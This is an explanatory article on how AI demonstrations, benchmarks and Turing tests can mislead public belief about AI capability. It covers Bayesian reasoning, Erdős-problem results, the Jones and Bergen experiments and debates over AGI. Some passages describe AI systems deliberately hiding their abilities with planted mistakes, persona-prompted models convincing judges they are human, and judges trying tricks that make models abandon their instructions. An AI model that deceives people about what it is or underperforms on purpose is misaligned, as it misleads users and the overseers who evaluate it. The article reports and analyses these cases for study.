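# Unrepresentative AI demonstrations and public beliefs about AI capabilities and safety

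## What a demonstration can show and when it misleads

A demonstration of artificial intelligence (AI) is a performance by an AI system, under conditions somebody chose, that is offered or taken as evidence of something wider. A famous example is the 1997 match in which IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Another came in May 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem of Paul Erdős. Safety researchers also give demonstrations, in which they may stage a case of a model deceiving its user, or report that a model came through a set of tests without doing anything harmful. People are interested in such events largely because of what they seem to imply about other tasks, other conditions and later systems.

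A demonstration's target claim is the wider statement that an audience draws from it, such as "AI can do this job" or "AI is safe". The demonstration is representative of that claim when its tasks, conditions and selection match those the claim is about, and loosely representative when they match only in part. A film of a robot folding towels on a laboratory bench may represent very well the claim that this robot can fold towels on that bench, but very badly the claim that it can do a family's laundry. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) makes the same point about benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which researchers score AI models. A score can be a good basis for predicting a model's answers to more questions from the same template but a poor one for predicting how it will do at open-ended professional work.

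### Existence, frequency and generality

A demonstration that an AI "can" do something may be meant to support any of three claims. For a phone assistant that calls restaurants, an existence claim is that it has booked a table by itself at least once. A frequency claim is that it gets nineteen bookings in twenty right. A generality claim is that an assistant able to book a table can also rebook a cancelled flight.

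A single genuine success shows that a system can do a task but gives almost no information about how often it will succeed. Zhu and Cai (2026) make this a rule in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, their review of AI agents, which are systems that act through software or machines as well as producing text. Showing a capability, they write, "does not establish a frequency of reliable success". They cite a test of customer-service agents in which a system that sometimes completed a task looked much less reliable when it had to succeed on repeated trials. Some researchers apply this rule to their own results. *Position* (2026) studies AI agents that do simulated science and defend general claims that their own data contradict. It ran each prompt five times and concludes that this failure occurs, but leaves open how common it is.

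Tests on Erdős's problems show that a model's ability to solve some problems may say little about how often it succeeds. The research organisation Epoch AI gave five models one attempt each at 68 open problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other models none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five problems solved at least once, while 172 attempts on the remaining problems produced no proof. A proof-checking program accepted the solutions, so Astra can solve some of these problems, but its success rate depends on what one counts. It solved problem 74 in six attempts out of six, problem 548 in one out of three, and 3% of the list when it had one attempt per problem. Someone who says that the model "can solve Erdős problems" is right, but the listener still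 doesn't know which of those rates to expect.

Generality claims are harder to test because the same observations fit many of them. Reynolds borrows a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two claims predict different colours for emeralds not examined by then. Similarly, success on a legal benchmark fits "general legal reasoning", but it also fits "answering legal questions when the text is supplied" and "recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources". These descriptions may predict the same results on every test item but different results when a lawyer asks for a memo that needs current authorities. More questions of the same sort may not show which description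 is correct.

### How much one success should move a belief

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result supports a claim. It is the probability of the observed result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that a person should hold after seeing the result:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 leaves the belief where it was.

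Suppose a viewer knows that a household robot loads a dishwasher correctly either 90% of the time or 10% of the time, and thinks the two rates equally likely. The viewer then sees one attempt, picked at random, and it succeeds. A success is nine times as likely at the 90% rate as at the 10% rate, so even odds become 9 to 1, and the viewer should be 90% confident that the robot has the higher rate.

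If the presenter instead films twenty attempts and shows the best, the film could look identical to one of a single attempt. But a good robot will almost certainly succeed at least once in twenty attempts, and a bad robot often will too. The bad robot fails all twenty times with probability 0.9^20, about 12%, so it succeeds at least once about 88% of the time. The likelihood ratio drops to 1/(1 − 0.9^20), about 1.14, so a viewer who started at even odds should raise the probability that the robot is good to only 53%.

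Even choosing the best of five attempts weakens the evidence. The ratio falls to about 2.4, and the viewer should be only 71% confident. A viewer who thinks the presenter is equally likely to have picked an attempt at random or chosen the best of twenty should be about 66% confident. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, but real attempts often are not. For example, a robot that drops one wet plate may drop them all. In the extreme case where all twenty attempts succeed or fail together, choosing the best one changes nothing and the ratio is 9 again.

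Disclosing every attempt removes most of the distortion. If the presenter reported all twenty attempts and only two had succeeded, the evidence would favour the robot being the bad one by 9^16 to 1, or nearly two quadrillion to one. Selecting which attempts to show does not weaken the evidence that a robot can do a task at all. A robot that cannot load a dishwasher will fail however many times it tries, so one authentic success proves that it can, regardless of how many attempts came before.

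A demonstration misleads when a viewer's belief changes more or less than the evidence warrants. A viewer who watches the best of twenty and becomes 90% confident is 37 percentage points too confident. One who sees a randomly drawn success but stays at 50%, suspecting a trick without any reason to, is 40 points too low. A demonstration can mislead without anyone lying, and whether or not the robot is good, since a true belief can rest on far too little evidence.

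### Where demonstrations part from their targets

A demonstration can differ from the claim it is meant to support in four main ways: the presenter selects which attempts to show, the tasks are easier or different, the conditions are artificial, or the system is a present one when the claim is about a future one.

Mathematicians have complained about selective reporting of AI results. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Terence Tao described "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Two researchers began logging AI attempts on Erdős problems in early 2026, and one or two in a hundred succeeded, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. The models have improved a great deal since then, but the reporting has improved less. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) still calls announced solutions "a numerator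 without a denominator".

Demonstrations described in the same words can involve different tasks. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the catalogue of Erdős problems, points out that many of the problems AI had solved were obscure, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of known techniques. Others, including the unit distance conjecture, were famous and had remained unsolved despite many papers on them. "AI solves an Erdős problem" describes both kinds, so a listener who has the wrong kind in mind will overrate or underrate the result.

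A demonstration's result depends on everything around the model as well as the model itself. Zhu and Cai attribute every result to a combination of the model, its supporting software, the environment and the person or institution that delegates the task. Changing the software alone can change the score. Hidden human help is the most troublesome condition, because it can undermine even the claim that the system can do the task at all. Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, gives an example in his 2024 essay *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*. By his account, shops without checkouts worked in good part because remote workers spent an hour or more on each customer, watching video to establish what was in the basket.

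The gap between present and future systems is the hardest to judge, and a demonstration can lead people to expect too much or too little. Brooks, in *3 Laws of Robotics*, estimates that a robot needs ten or more years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it works 99.9% of the time. If he is right, a film of a robot doing housework is a poor guide to next year's products. Software can improve much faster. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) keeps a running tally of 68 problems, all of which were open in August 2026, and 17 had been solved by 29 October. The tally includes solutions by humans as well as AI, so it does not measure any one model's performance, but it would have been unwise to treat the August results as a lasting limit.

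Safety tests face the same difficulties. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists three requirements for inferring behaviour in use from behaviour in a test: enough data to tell a real difference from chance, test inputs that represent real use, and robustness beyond the particular items tested. All three concern the system under test, so a claim about its successor needs a further premise about how similar the two systems are.

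No demonstration matches its target in every respect, so if any mismatch made a demonstration worthless, nobody could learn anything from one. A mismatch matters when it changes the likelihood ratio by making the result more or less probable if the target claim is true or if it is false. The colour of the robot's kitchen probably affects neither probability, but using plates already rinsed and stacked by size may well affect both.

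### Performance and competence

Many claims about how general a system's abilities are are inferences from what it did to what it can do. Cognitive scientists distinguish the two with terms from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Performance is what a system does on a given occasion, and competence is its underlying knowledge or capacity.

Brooks has long argued that audiences confuse performance with competence. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) pointed to the chess programs of the day, which outplayed every human but could not explain a move or teach a beginner as a strong player can. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, Brooks (2017) described the inference: people hear that a system has performed a task and credit it with the general competence they would expect of a person who performed it.

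This habit is sensible when judging people. Anyone who can caption a photograph "a baby with a stuffed toy" can also point to the baby. The likelihood ratio is high because someone who couldn't find the baby would be unlikely to write that caption. The image-labelling software that Brooks discussed in 2015 produced such captions with only a vague, probabilistic estimate of where the baby was, so its captions were much weaker evidence that it could find the baby.

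Brooks is a less reliable guide to what particular systems lack. In his 2024 essay, he asserted that language models "cannot reason at all". Two years later, AI had settled the unit distance conjecture. Adamczewski and Bloom call the solutions to that and two other famous problems a watershed for AI in mathematical research. Discounting every success as mere performance also leads to errors.

Failures need to be interpreted as carefully as successes, because they don't always show that an ability is missing. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of infants, who drop their toys but stare longer at an object that floats unsupported than at one resting on a surface. They know that things fall, and poor control of their hands may hide that knowledge. Similarly, image classifiers label certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle" or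 "school bus", but they have to pick from a fixed list of labels and can't answer "none of these". Their errors therefore don't prove that they see nothing as people do. When Firestone and a colleague made people choose from the same kind of list, people's choices agreed with the machine's more often than chance would predict.

Some failures can still be good evidence of a missing competence. Researchers once suspected that only their vocal tract kept chimpanzees from speaking, so they raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Because the vocal tract could not explain this failure, it was much better evidence of a missing competence than the failure to speak. Firestone recommends testing machines the same way, by removing the constraint and checking whether they still fail.

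The procedure has overturned some verdicts about language models. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a study in which people beat models at following deeply nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When the prompt included a few worked examples, the models did at least as well as the people. The well-known failure to count the letters in "strawberry" has a similar explanation. A model receives text in chunks that may be several letters long, so *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) likens the mistake to a limit of perception and warns against drawing strong conclusions from it about the model's other abilities. In terms of the likelihood ratio, a failure is weak evidence of incompetence when a competent system would probably have failed too.

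Millière and Rathkopf compare the two errors to two students, one who passes an exam by cheating and one who knows the material but fails from nerves. They complain that language model researchers look almost exclusively for the first kind of case. Their complaint is about a research community trying to restrain hype, and it may not apply to the public.

### The argument about public belief

These distinctions allow a precise statement of a common worry about AI demonstrations:

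1. People see an AI system perform.
2. They infer a wider claim from the performance.
3. The performance is weak evidence for that claim.
4. They believe the claim more than the evidence warrants.
5. This affects their views on what AI can do, or on whether it is safe.

The classic case is the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and must tell a machine from a person. The performance is that the judge mistakes the machine for a person, and one target claim people draw from it is that machines can now think.

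Step 3 is about the evidence, and depends on how well the demonstration matches the claim and whether the test measures the ability it is said to measure, which psychologists call construct validity. Steps 2 and 4 are about audiences, so analyzing the test cannot establish them. Step 4 does not follow from step 3, because weak evidence does not always mislead people. For example, people who take a polished product video for an advertisement may hardly change their minds.

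Step 4 is also the hardest to show. A researcher has to measure how far a belief moved and how far it should have moved, which requires estimating how probable the demonstration was if the target claim were false. That estimate is very rough when companies do not disclose their failed attempts. Step 5 can fail even when the other steps hold, because someone may come to overrate how well a chatbot converses without changing their mind about AI's effect on jobs or its dangers.

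The argument also applies in reverse. People who see a model miscount the letters in a word may infer that it cannot reason, and then give too little weight to its proofs. Both errors could occur among the same public, and opinion might then look about right in surveys that report only an average, because the overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

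## What passing a Turing test establishes

### Turing's game

The mathematician Alan Turing devised his test to replace the question "Can machines think?". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) argued that answering that question from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would amount to taking an opinion poll, which he considered absurd. He instead proposed a party game in which a man and a woman sit out of sight and answer typed questions from an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the version that most researchers now treat as standard, a machine and a person each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

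Because the game is played by typing, the interrogator can't see or hear the players but can ask them about almost anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, an addition sum and a chess problem. He compared the game to an oral examination, which tests whether a candidate understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion". In his invented example, the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in a line of verse, then suggests "a winter's day", and challenges each answer. Most of the game's value as evidence comes from follow-up questions like these, because a machine that was only reciting would be unlikely to answer them well on every subject.

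Turing conceded that the game might be unfair to machines, since a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He thought this objection was strong but would not matter if a machine played well. A pass was therefore meant to be good evidence of intelligence, while a failure might prove little. He also expected that a machine would have to hide some of its abilities, making arithmetic mistakes on purpose so that its accuracy didn't give it away to the interrogator. In his sample dialogue, the witness takes about thirty seconds to add two numbers, and the printed answer is wrong by a hundred.

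In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Some later organisers turned this forecast into a rule that a machine passes if it fools 30% of its judges, but the paper sets no pass mark. A judge who is right 70% of the time can usually tell the machine from the person, and Turing's own criterion was whether the interrogator would err as often as in the game between a man and a woman.

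Turing asked "whether there are imaginable computers which would do well" in the test, not whether the computers of 1950 would. One possible computer that does well is enough to make the answer yes. Whether a particular machine does well depends on how often it succeeds, and whether its success shows that it thinks depends on how far its performance generalizes beyond the test.

### How a persona lowers the bar

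In the mid-1960s, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum showed that a very simple program can seem human. His program, ELIZA, played a psychotherapist. It looked for trigger words and turned the user's statements back as questions, with the pronouns swapped. People still credited it with human qualities, a tendency now known as the ELIZA effect. The role helped a great deal because therapists often answer a question with another question, so a user could take an empty reply for professional technique.

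Programs of this kind did surprisingly well at the first contest for the Loebner Prize, held at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991 and billed as the first real Turing test. Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist and one of the referees, recounts in his critique, *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994), that the organisers knew no program of the time could pass an open test, so they restricted each conversation to a single topic and forbade the judges to use "trickery or guile". They also chose judges with no special knowledge of computing. Ten judges each spent about seven minutes with each of six programs and two people. On average they ranked both people above every program, but five of the ten classified the winning program as human.

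The winner's topic was "whimsical conversation", which, as Shieber points out, is a style rather than a topic. Any non sequitur could be taken as whimsy, so no answer could count against the program. When asked how he would have unmasked it, the program's author said he would type gibberish and see whether the program later repeated it word for word, but the rule against trickery prohibited this.

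Shieber calls this strategy "PARRY's finesse", after an earlier program that imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read transcripts did no better than chance at telling PARRY from real patients, because real patients also gave evasive and disconnected answers. Weizenbaum replied with a mock model of a patient who never responds, which could run on a typewriter with no computer attached. The psychiatrists were experts in the behaviour they were judging, so expertise is not enough to identify a program when all its failures fit the persona.

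Organisers of the Loebner contest later dropped the limit on topics but still let programs adopt a persona. According to *Human-Computer Conversation*, the program that won in 1998 played a 14-year-old girl stranded on a desert island and using the web to call for rescue. The chatbot Eugene Goostman also played a teenager at a 2014 event organised by the University of Reading. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in a second language, and 33% of the judges took it for a human after five-minute chats. The university announced that the chatbot had passed the test because the figure was above 30%.

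Posing as a 13-year-old boy with imperfect English makes a weak program harder to detect. An ignorant or garbled answer is normally much more probable from a weak program than from a person, so it is strong evidence of a program. But such a boy might well give the same answer, which brings the ratio of the two probabilities (the likelihood ratio) close to 1, and the judge learns little from asking more questions.

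The 1991 contest also led people to underrate machines. Robert Epstein, one of its organisers, concluded from it that the field had made little progress in twenty-five years. Shieber answered with a story about an annual prize for human-powered flight, founded in 1492. The first winner wears big springs on his shoes. Nobody can invent the aerofoil in a year, so later entrants all build bigger springs. After twenty-five years the committee announces that flight has made no progress, although scientists have learned a good deal about anatomy and how birds fly. A test that rewards tricks is poor evidence about the underlying science, whether the programs do well or badly.

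### Jones and Bergen's experiments

The best evidence that a machine has passed an open test comes from Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists who began the work at the University of California San Diego. They first reported it in a 2025 preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026 and adds a longer experiment with a newer model.

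Jones and Bergen put no limit on topics or trickery. Each judge used a split screen to chat with a person and a machine simultaneously for up to five minutes, then chose which was the human. This three-party test is harder for the machine than a two-party test, in which the judge talks to one witness and decides whether it is human, because the judge can compare the machine with a real person and knows that exactly one of the two is artificial. Jones and Bergen ran the experiment first with 126 psychology undergraduates and then with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Both studies were preregistered, meaning that the researchers had published their hypotheses in advance. The participants took turns as judges and human witnesses, and played 1,023 games in total.

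The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, and a version of ELIZA. ELIZA was included to check whether the judges were guessing at random, in which case it would have won half its games. GPT-4.5 and Llama played under two sets of instructions. The minimal prompt instructed the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and explained that it was in a Turing test. The persona prompt added a character to play, an introverted 19-year-old who knew internet culture, used slang and, as the preprint shows, kept replies very short. Both prompts included background facts such as recent news, and the software delayed each message so that instant replies would not reveal the machine.

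The table gives the share of games in which the judge chose the machine as the human.

| System | Prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% |

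If judges could not tell a machine from a person, it would win 50% of its games. With the persona prompt, Llama's win rate was not significantly below 50% in either group, and GPT-4.5's was clearly above 50% in both. Under the 30% rule used in 2014, GPT-4.5 and Llama would have passed even with the minimal prompt, and ELIZA would have come within three percentage points of passing among Prolific participants.

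Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time. If the test is one of indistinguishability, the model arguably failed, because anyone who reversed every verdict would have identified the human 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem to a stranger, so a successful machine need only resemble the more convincing ones. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well as the model if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

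The persona prompt made the largest difference in the table, doubling GPT-4.5's score. GPT-4o played only with the minimal prompt, so someone who saw only the headline figures of 73% for GPT-4.5 and 21% for GPT-4o might conclude that GPT-4.5 was far better at imitation. With the same minimal prompt, GPT-4.5 scored 36%. In an earlier two-party experiment that Jones and Bergen cite, judges took GPT-4o with a persona prompt for a human 77% of the time.

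The researchers chose the persona prompt and the two models after trying out five prompts and seven models. This selection differs from filming twenty attempts and releasing the best, because they ran the chosen combinations again with new participants and counted every game. The earlier trials therefore did not inflate the 73%. But the 73% is for a prompt they had picked because it worked, and a prompt written without such trials would probably do worse.

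The third experiment, which is new in the journal version, used fifteen-minute games and 205 participants from Prolific. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. With the same persona prompt, judges chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games and Llama in 56%, while ELIZA fell to 17%. The drop from GPT-4.5's 76% on Prolific to GPT-5's 59% can't be attributed to the ten extra minutes, because the model changed as well. Llama gives a cleaner comparison. It went from 65% to 56% in the same kind of population, a drop small enough to be chance. The extra time may have helped ordinary judges a little, but they still did not pick out the human more often than chance against either model.

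### What the judges tested

Turing imagined an interrogator asking about sonnets, sums and chess. The judges in the five-minute studies mostly made small talk. They asked about daily activities or personal details in 61% of games and about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They asked questions that tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When the judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style, such as a typo or a natural turn of phrase, followed by how smoothly the conversation flowed.

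Jones and Bergen found that some of the judges' most popular questions, such as those about the weather or human experiences, were among the least effective, perhaps because models learn from huge amounts of text in which people describe such things. Judges did best when they said something bizarre, such as a string of random letters, or tried a standard trick for making a model abandon its instructions. The winning programmer in 1991 had recommended much the same thing. Few judges used these approaches, and those who did may simply have been better judges.

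Judges also took too much knowledge as a sign of a machine. At the Loebner contest, three judges mistook a woman who knew a great deal about Shakespeare for a computer, at least one of them because she knew too much. In the newer experiments, judges' verdicts were among the most accurate when they decided that a witness was human because it did not know something. Some judges even took ELIZA for a human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. The judges were comparing each witness with their ideas of both an AI and a person, and those ideas change over time.

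Jones and Bergen suggest that the test now measures humanlikeness more than intelligence. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models won by making humanlike mistakes, which he doesn't think is the kind of intelligence Turing had in mind. This is only partly fair to Turing, who expected a machine to make mistakes on purpose. But Turing's machine would be hiding its skill from an interrogator who was probing for it, and most of the judges in San Diego's experiments didn't probe for such skill.

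The passes are evidence of real conversational skill, but they are much weaker evidence about reasoning, which the judges seldom tested. A human manner alone would not have been enough to pass, because the model had to keep up its character while answering whatever a stranger chose to ask, for fifteen minutes in the last experiment. ELIZA could not do that. Jones and Bergen give a different reason why the models cannot have won by tricks alone, which is that in a three-party test the machine must seem more human than the real person beside it at least half the time. Their argument is weaker because a machine can beat a real person if the judge goes by style, and the persona prompt changed little except the model's manner.

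### A test with the opposite result

Jones and Bergen cite earlier three-party tests in which judges identified older language models more than 90% of the time. One of these tests followed Turing's instructions especially closely, with no time limit and with the original game between a man and a woman as a benchmark. All but one of its participants correctly identified the machine. The experimenters argued that the studies reporting a pass had not followed Turing's instructions faithfully.

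Several differences besides the rigor of the test could have lowered the machine's score in the more rigorous experiment. That experiment used GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4.5, and the two experiments also differed in their prompts, judges and time allowed.

The two results also conflict less than they seem to. In San Diego, judges identified the human in 79% of the games in which GPT-4o had only the minimal prompt, and GPT-4o is closer in age to GPT-4 Turbo than GPT-4.5 is. So part of the gap appeared even in five-minute games with lay judges. Longer games can explain some of the rest, but Llama's results suggest that going from five minutes to fifteen makes only a modest difference. Separating the causes would require testing both models with the same prompts, judges and time limits. Until then, the earlier result is good evidence that GPT-4 Turbo failed under the conditions of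 that test, but weak evidence about how GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 would have done.

### Imitation in other tasks

A machine that passes for human in conversation might be easy to spot in other tasks. The largest study of this question is *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026. The researchers collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems in six tasks. The three language tasks were captioning images, giving a word in response to another word, and conversation. The three vision tasks were estimating colours, listing the objects in a picture, and predicting where people look. In 72,191 trials, judges then said whether a response came from a human or a machine.

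*Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, a preprint by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, calls its tests "Turing-like" because the judges did not question anyone. A judge read a finished caption, word or conversation and classified it. The preprint reports the following rates for the language tasks.

| Task | Human responses judged human | AI responses judged AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 67% | 46% | 56.5% |
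| Word association | 58% | 47% | 52.5% |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 56.5% |

Random guessing would average 50%, so the judges did only slightly better than chance on each of the three tasks. They did worst at word association, where a single word gives a judge very little evidence, so this result need not mean that machines are better at associating words than at conversing. A machine's pass rate depends on both how well it does the task and how much the task reveals, and comparing pass rates between tasks doesn't separate the two.

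Recognition rates also varied between systems within each task. Judges recognised 60% of the captions by ClipCap but 37% of those by BLIP. They did better with conversations about technology than with those about music. Many of the systems were old by 2026, so the rates are a poor guide to what current models can do.

Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a system imitated people and how well it scored on conventional measures of performance. For example, judges found the chatbot Blenderbot slightly harder to detect than ChatGPT-3.5, though ChatGPT-3.5 was more capable by most other standards. If good and bad systems are about equally likely to pass for human, a pass is little evidence that a system is good. This holds only for the systems and tasks in the study, and a program as crude as ELIZA still fails where modern models pass.

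Simple machine-learning programs were much better than people at telling which responses came from AI, so the AI responses still differed from human ones in ways that a program could detect even when human judges could not. Passing a Turing test therefore shows only that a particular kind of judge could not tell the AI's responses from a person's.

### Which claims a pass supports

In most tasks, one authentic success proves that a system can do the task. But success in the Turing test is a judge's mistake, and judges make mistakes even with bad programs. A perfect imitator would fool the judge in half of all three-party games, and ELIZA did so in 23%. Someone who initially thought a program was equally likely to be either one should be only 68% confident that it was the perfect imitator after one game in which the judge was fooled. Passing depends on how often judges are fooled, so it takes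 hundreds of games to show that a machine can pass.

Jones and Bergen's games show that ordinary people, given five or fifteen minutes and a real person for comparison, choose some machines as the human at least half the time. Eugene Goostman's result does not support this claim, because its 33% rate is well below half and its persona gave judges a reason to excuse its errors.

The win rates support narrower claims because they depend on the prompt and the judges. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with a tested persona prompt, in chats of up to five minutes, against lay judges who had no reward for being right. With a different prompt, it won 36%. Llama's win rate differed by about twenty points between undergraduate judges and the other judges, perhaps because the undergraduates could ask one another about campus life and current slang. These rates don't measure how often chatbots deceive people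 in daily life. That rate could be higher, since people online are seldom told that one of their two correspondents is a machine. It could also be much lower, since a model will often say that it is an AI unless instructed otherwise.

A model that passes as human in a short chat with a stranger can probably also deceive strangers about what it is in other short chats, which matters for fraud. Jones and Bergen go further and suggest that such systems could replace people in parts of jobs that consist of brief conversations. Passing the test supports the claim that customers might not notice the change, but it doesn't show that the machine would do the work properly, since a customer-service agent has to grant the right refund as well as sound like a person.

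Passing gives much less support to the claim that a machine can think or has artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly human breadth of ability. That claim depends on Turing's inference from good conversation to general ability, which was plausible because his interrogator would ask about every field and follow up on the answers. When judges ask about someone's weekend, a system with poor reasoning may pass nearly as often as one with good reasoning. Giving GPT-5 problems to solve would show more about whether it can reason than a Turing test would.

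Failing a Turing test is also weak evidence about intelligence. Among the undergraduates, GPT-4.5 failed with the minimal prompt and passed with the persona prompt, though its knowledge was the same both times. Bergen's explanation in the UC San Diego article is that the models can seem human but may be less able to work out for themselves what that takes. This is a specific limitation, and it would be wrong to infer from the 36% that the model was little better than ELIZA at anything else.

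### Longer tests and expert judges

Jones and Bergen propose making the test harder with conversations of an hour or more, judges who are experts in AI or psychology, payment for correct verdicts, and practice with feedback. Some evidence already exists on the first two.

The evidence on whether expertise helps judges is mixed. In San Diego, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted a judge's accuracy, but those judges were students and online workers describing their own knowledge. Zhang and colleagues found that 33 AI experts recognised AI responses more accurately than other judges did, even though the experts could only read the responses, not ask questions. Experts who could ask questions would presumably do even better, since they would know to send nonsense, try to override the model's instructions, or ask about obscure subjects to see whether the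 witness knew too much.

Longer conversations seem to help judges tell humans from machines, but not by much at the lengths tried so far. When Zhang and colleagues extended some conversations from 24 messages to 48, recent language models passed for human less often. But in the fifteen-minute experiment, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. An hour would let judges do things that fifteen minutes of small talk does not, such as returning to an earlier answer to check it for consistency, or teaching the witness something new and asking it to use it.

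Passing a harder test could be stronger evidence of deep understanding, depending on how the judges use the time. To take invented numbers, suppose that in a short chat a fluent system with shallow understanding passes 60% of the time and one with deep understanding passes 70%. The likelihood ratio for deep understanding is then about 1.2, so a pass is very weak evidence of it. Now suppose that experts spend an hour on the kind of examination Turing described, and that the shallow system passes 5% of the time and the deep one 50%. The ratio is then 10, although both systems pass less often.

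Experts who spent the hour looking only for signs of a machine would not improve the ratio in this way. They might identify both systems by their phrasing, or by a reaction to gibberish that no person would have, without learning how well either understands anything. Knowing too much is also one of those signs, so a machine with wide knowledge would still have to hide some of it to pass. An examiner who wants to know how much a machine understands can ask it the same questions without requiring it to pretend to be a person.

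## What people conclude when a machine passes

Many AI researchers had lost interest in the Turing test long before a machine passed one. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Hayes and Ford argued that passing it was not a sensible goal and that pursuing it was harming their field. The philosopher Markus Pantsar notes that the reported passes have had little effect on AI researchers. The general public seems to care more. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in Scientific American in 2017 that people often, and in his view wrongly, see the test as showing whether machines "have truly arrived".

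### "It passed, so it is intelligent"

The simplest inference from a pass has two premises:

1. A machine has passed for human in conversation.
2. Only an intelligent machine could do that.

Jones and Bergen ran the experiments that best support the first premise, but they do not accept the second. Some coverage has been less careful. In a 2026 article for the University of California, Erika Johnson cites their result while reporting an argument that AGI has already arrived, and adds that judges took GPT-4.5 for a human "much more often than actual humans".

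The claim that GPT-4.5 seemed "more human than humans" is misleading. Judges had to choose which of two witnesses was human, so people won 27% of their games against GPT-4.5 because the model won the other 73%. Against ELIZA, people won 77%. How often real people are judged human in this test depends on the opponents and judges, so a model can be "more human than humans" only against particular opponents and judges.

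Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, from 2025, called the Turing test the primary benchmark for machine intelligence since 1950. That may be a fair account of public discussion, but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that researchers and companies mostly judge AI systems by their scores on sets of problems, and that companies announce new models with those scores.

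The best-known objection to the second premise is that the test measures the judges. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, Marcus called it "a test of human gullibility". He pointed out that the judges were untrained, the chats were short, and GPT-4.5 had needed instructions to play a slangy introvert. The chatbot Eugene Goostman had fooled people in 2014 by changing the subject and making jokes, and Marcus thinks that chatbot contributed nothing of lasting value to AI.

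ELIZA fooled the same judges much less often, so gullibility cannot be the whole explanation. Marcus also wrote that ChatGPT without a persona lost to ELIZA. GPT-4o did, by two percentage points, but GPT-4.5 beat ELIZA with the same minimal prompt. The judges mostly made small talk, which is a better reason to doubt the second premise.

Marcus would rather test comprehension by having a machine watch a new television episode and answer questions about it, such as who is lying to whom. When he wrote about the 2025 result, nobody had fully built such a test, and he thought it might cost $25 million to $50 million. He was willing to bet that no system of the time would come close to human performance.

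### The stronger case for AGI

A much better argument gives the Turing test only a small part. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an invited comment in the journal *Nature*, argued that large language models already have general intelligence. One of the four, Leon Bergen, is a different person from the Benjamin Bergen who ran the Turing tests, though both work at UC San Diego. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

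1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do.
2. We decide whether other people are intelligent from what they say and do, and no single test settles the matter.
3. We should judge machines by the same standard, so we should not demand perfection, a body or independent goals.
4. Current language models meet that standard.

Chen and colleagues sorted the evidence for the fourth premise into three tiers. The lowest, the Turing-test level, covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people achieve. They held that models had reached the first two tiers and that nobody should demand the third, since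 we don't demand it of people.

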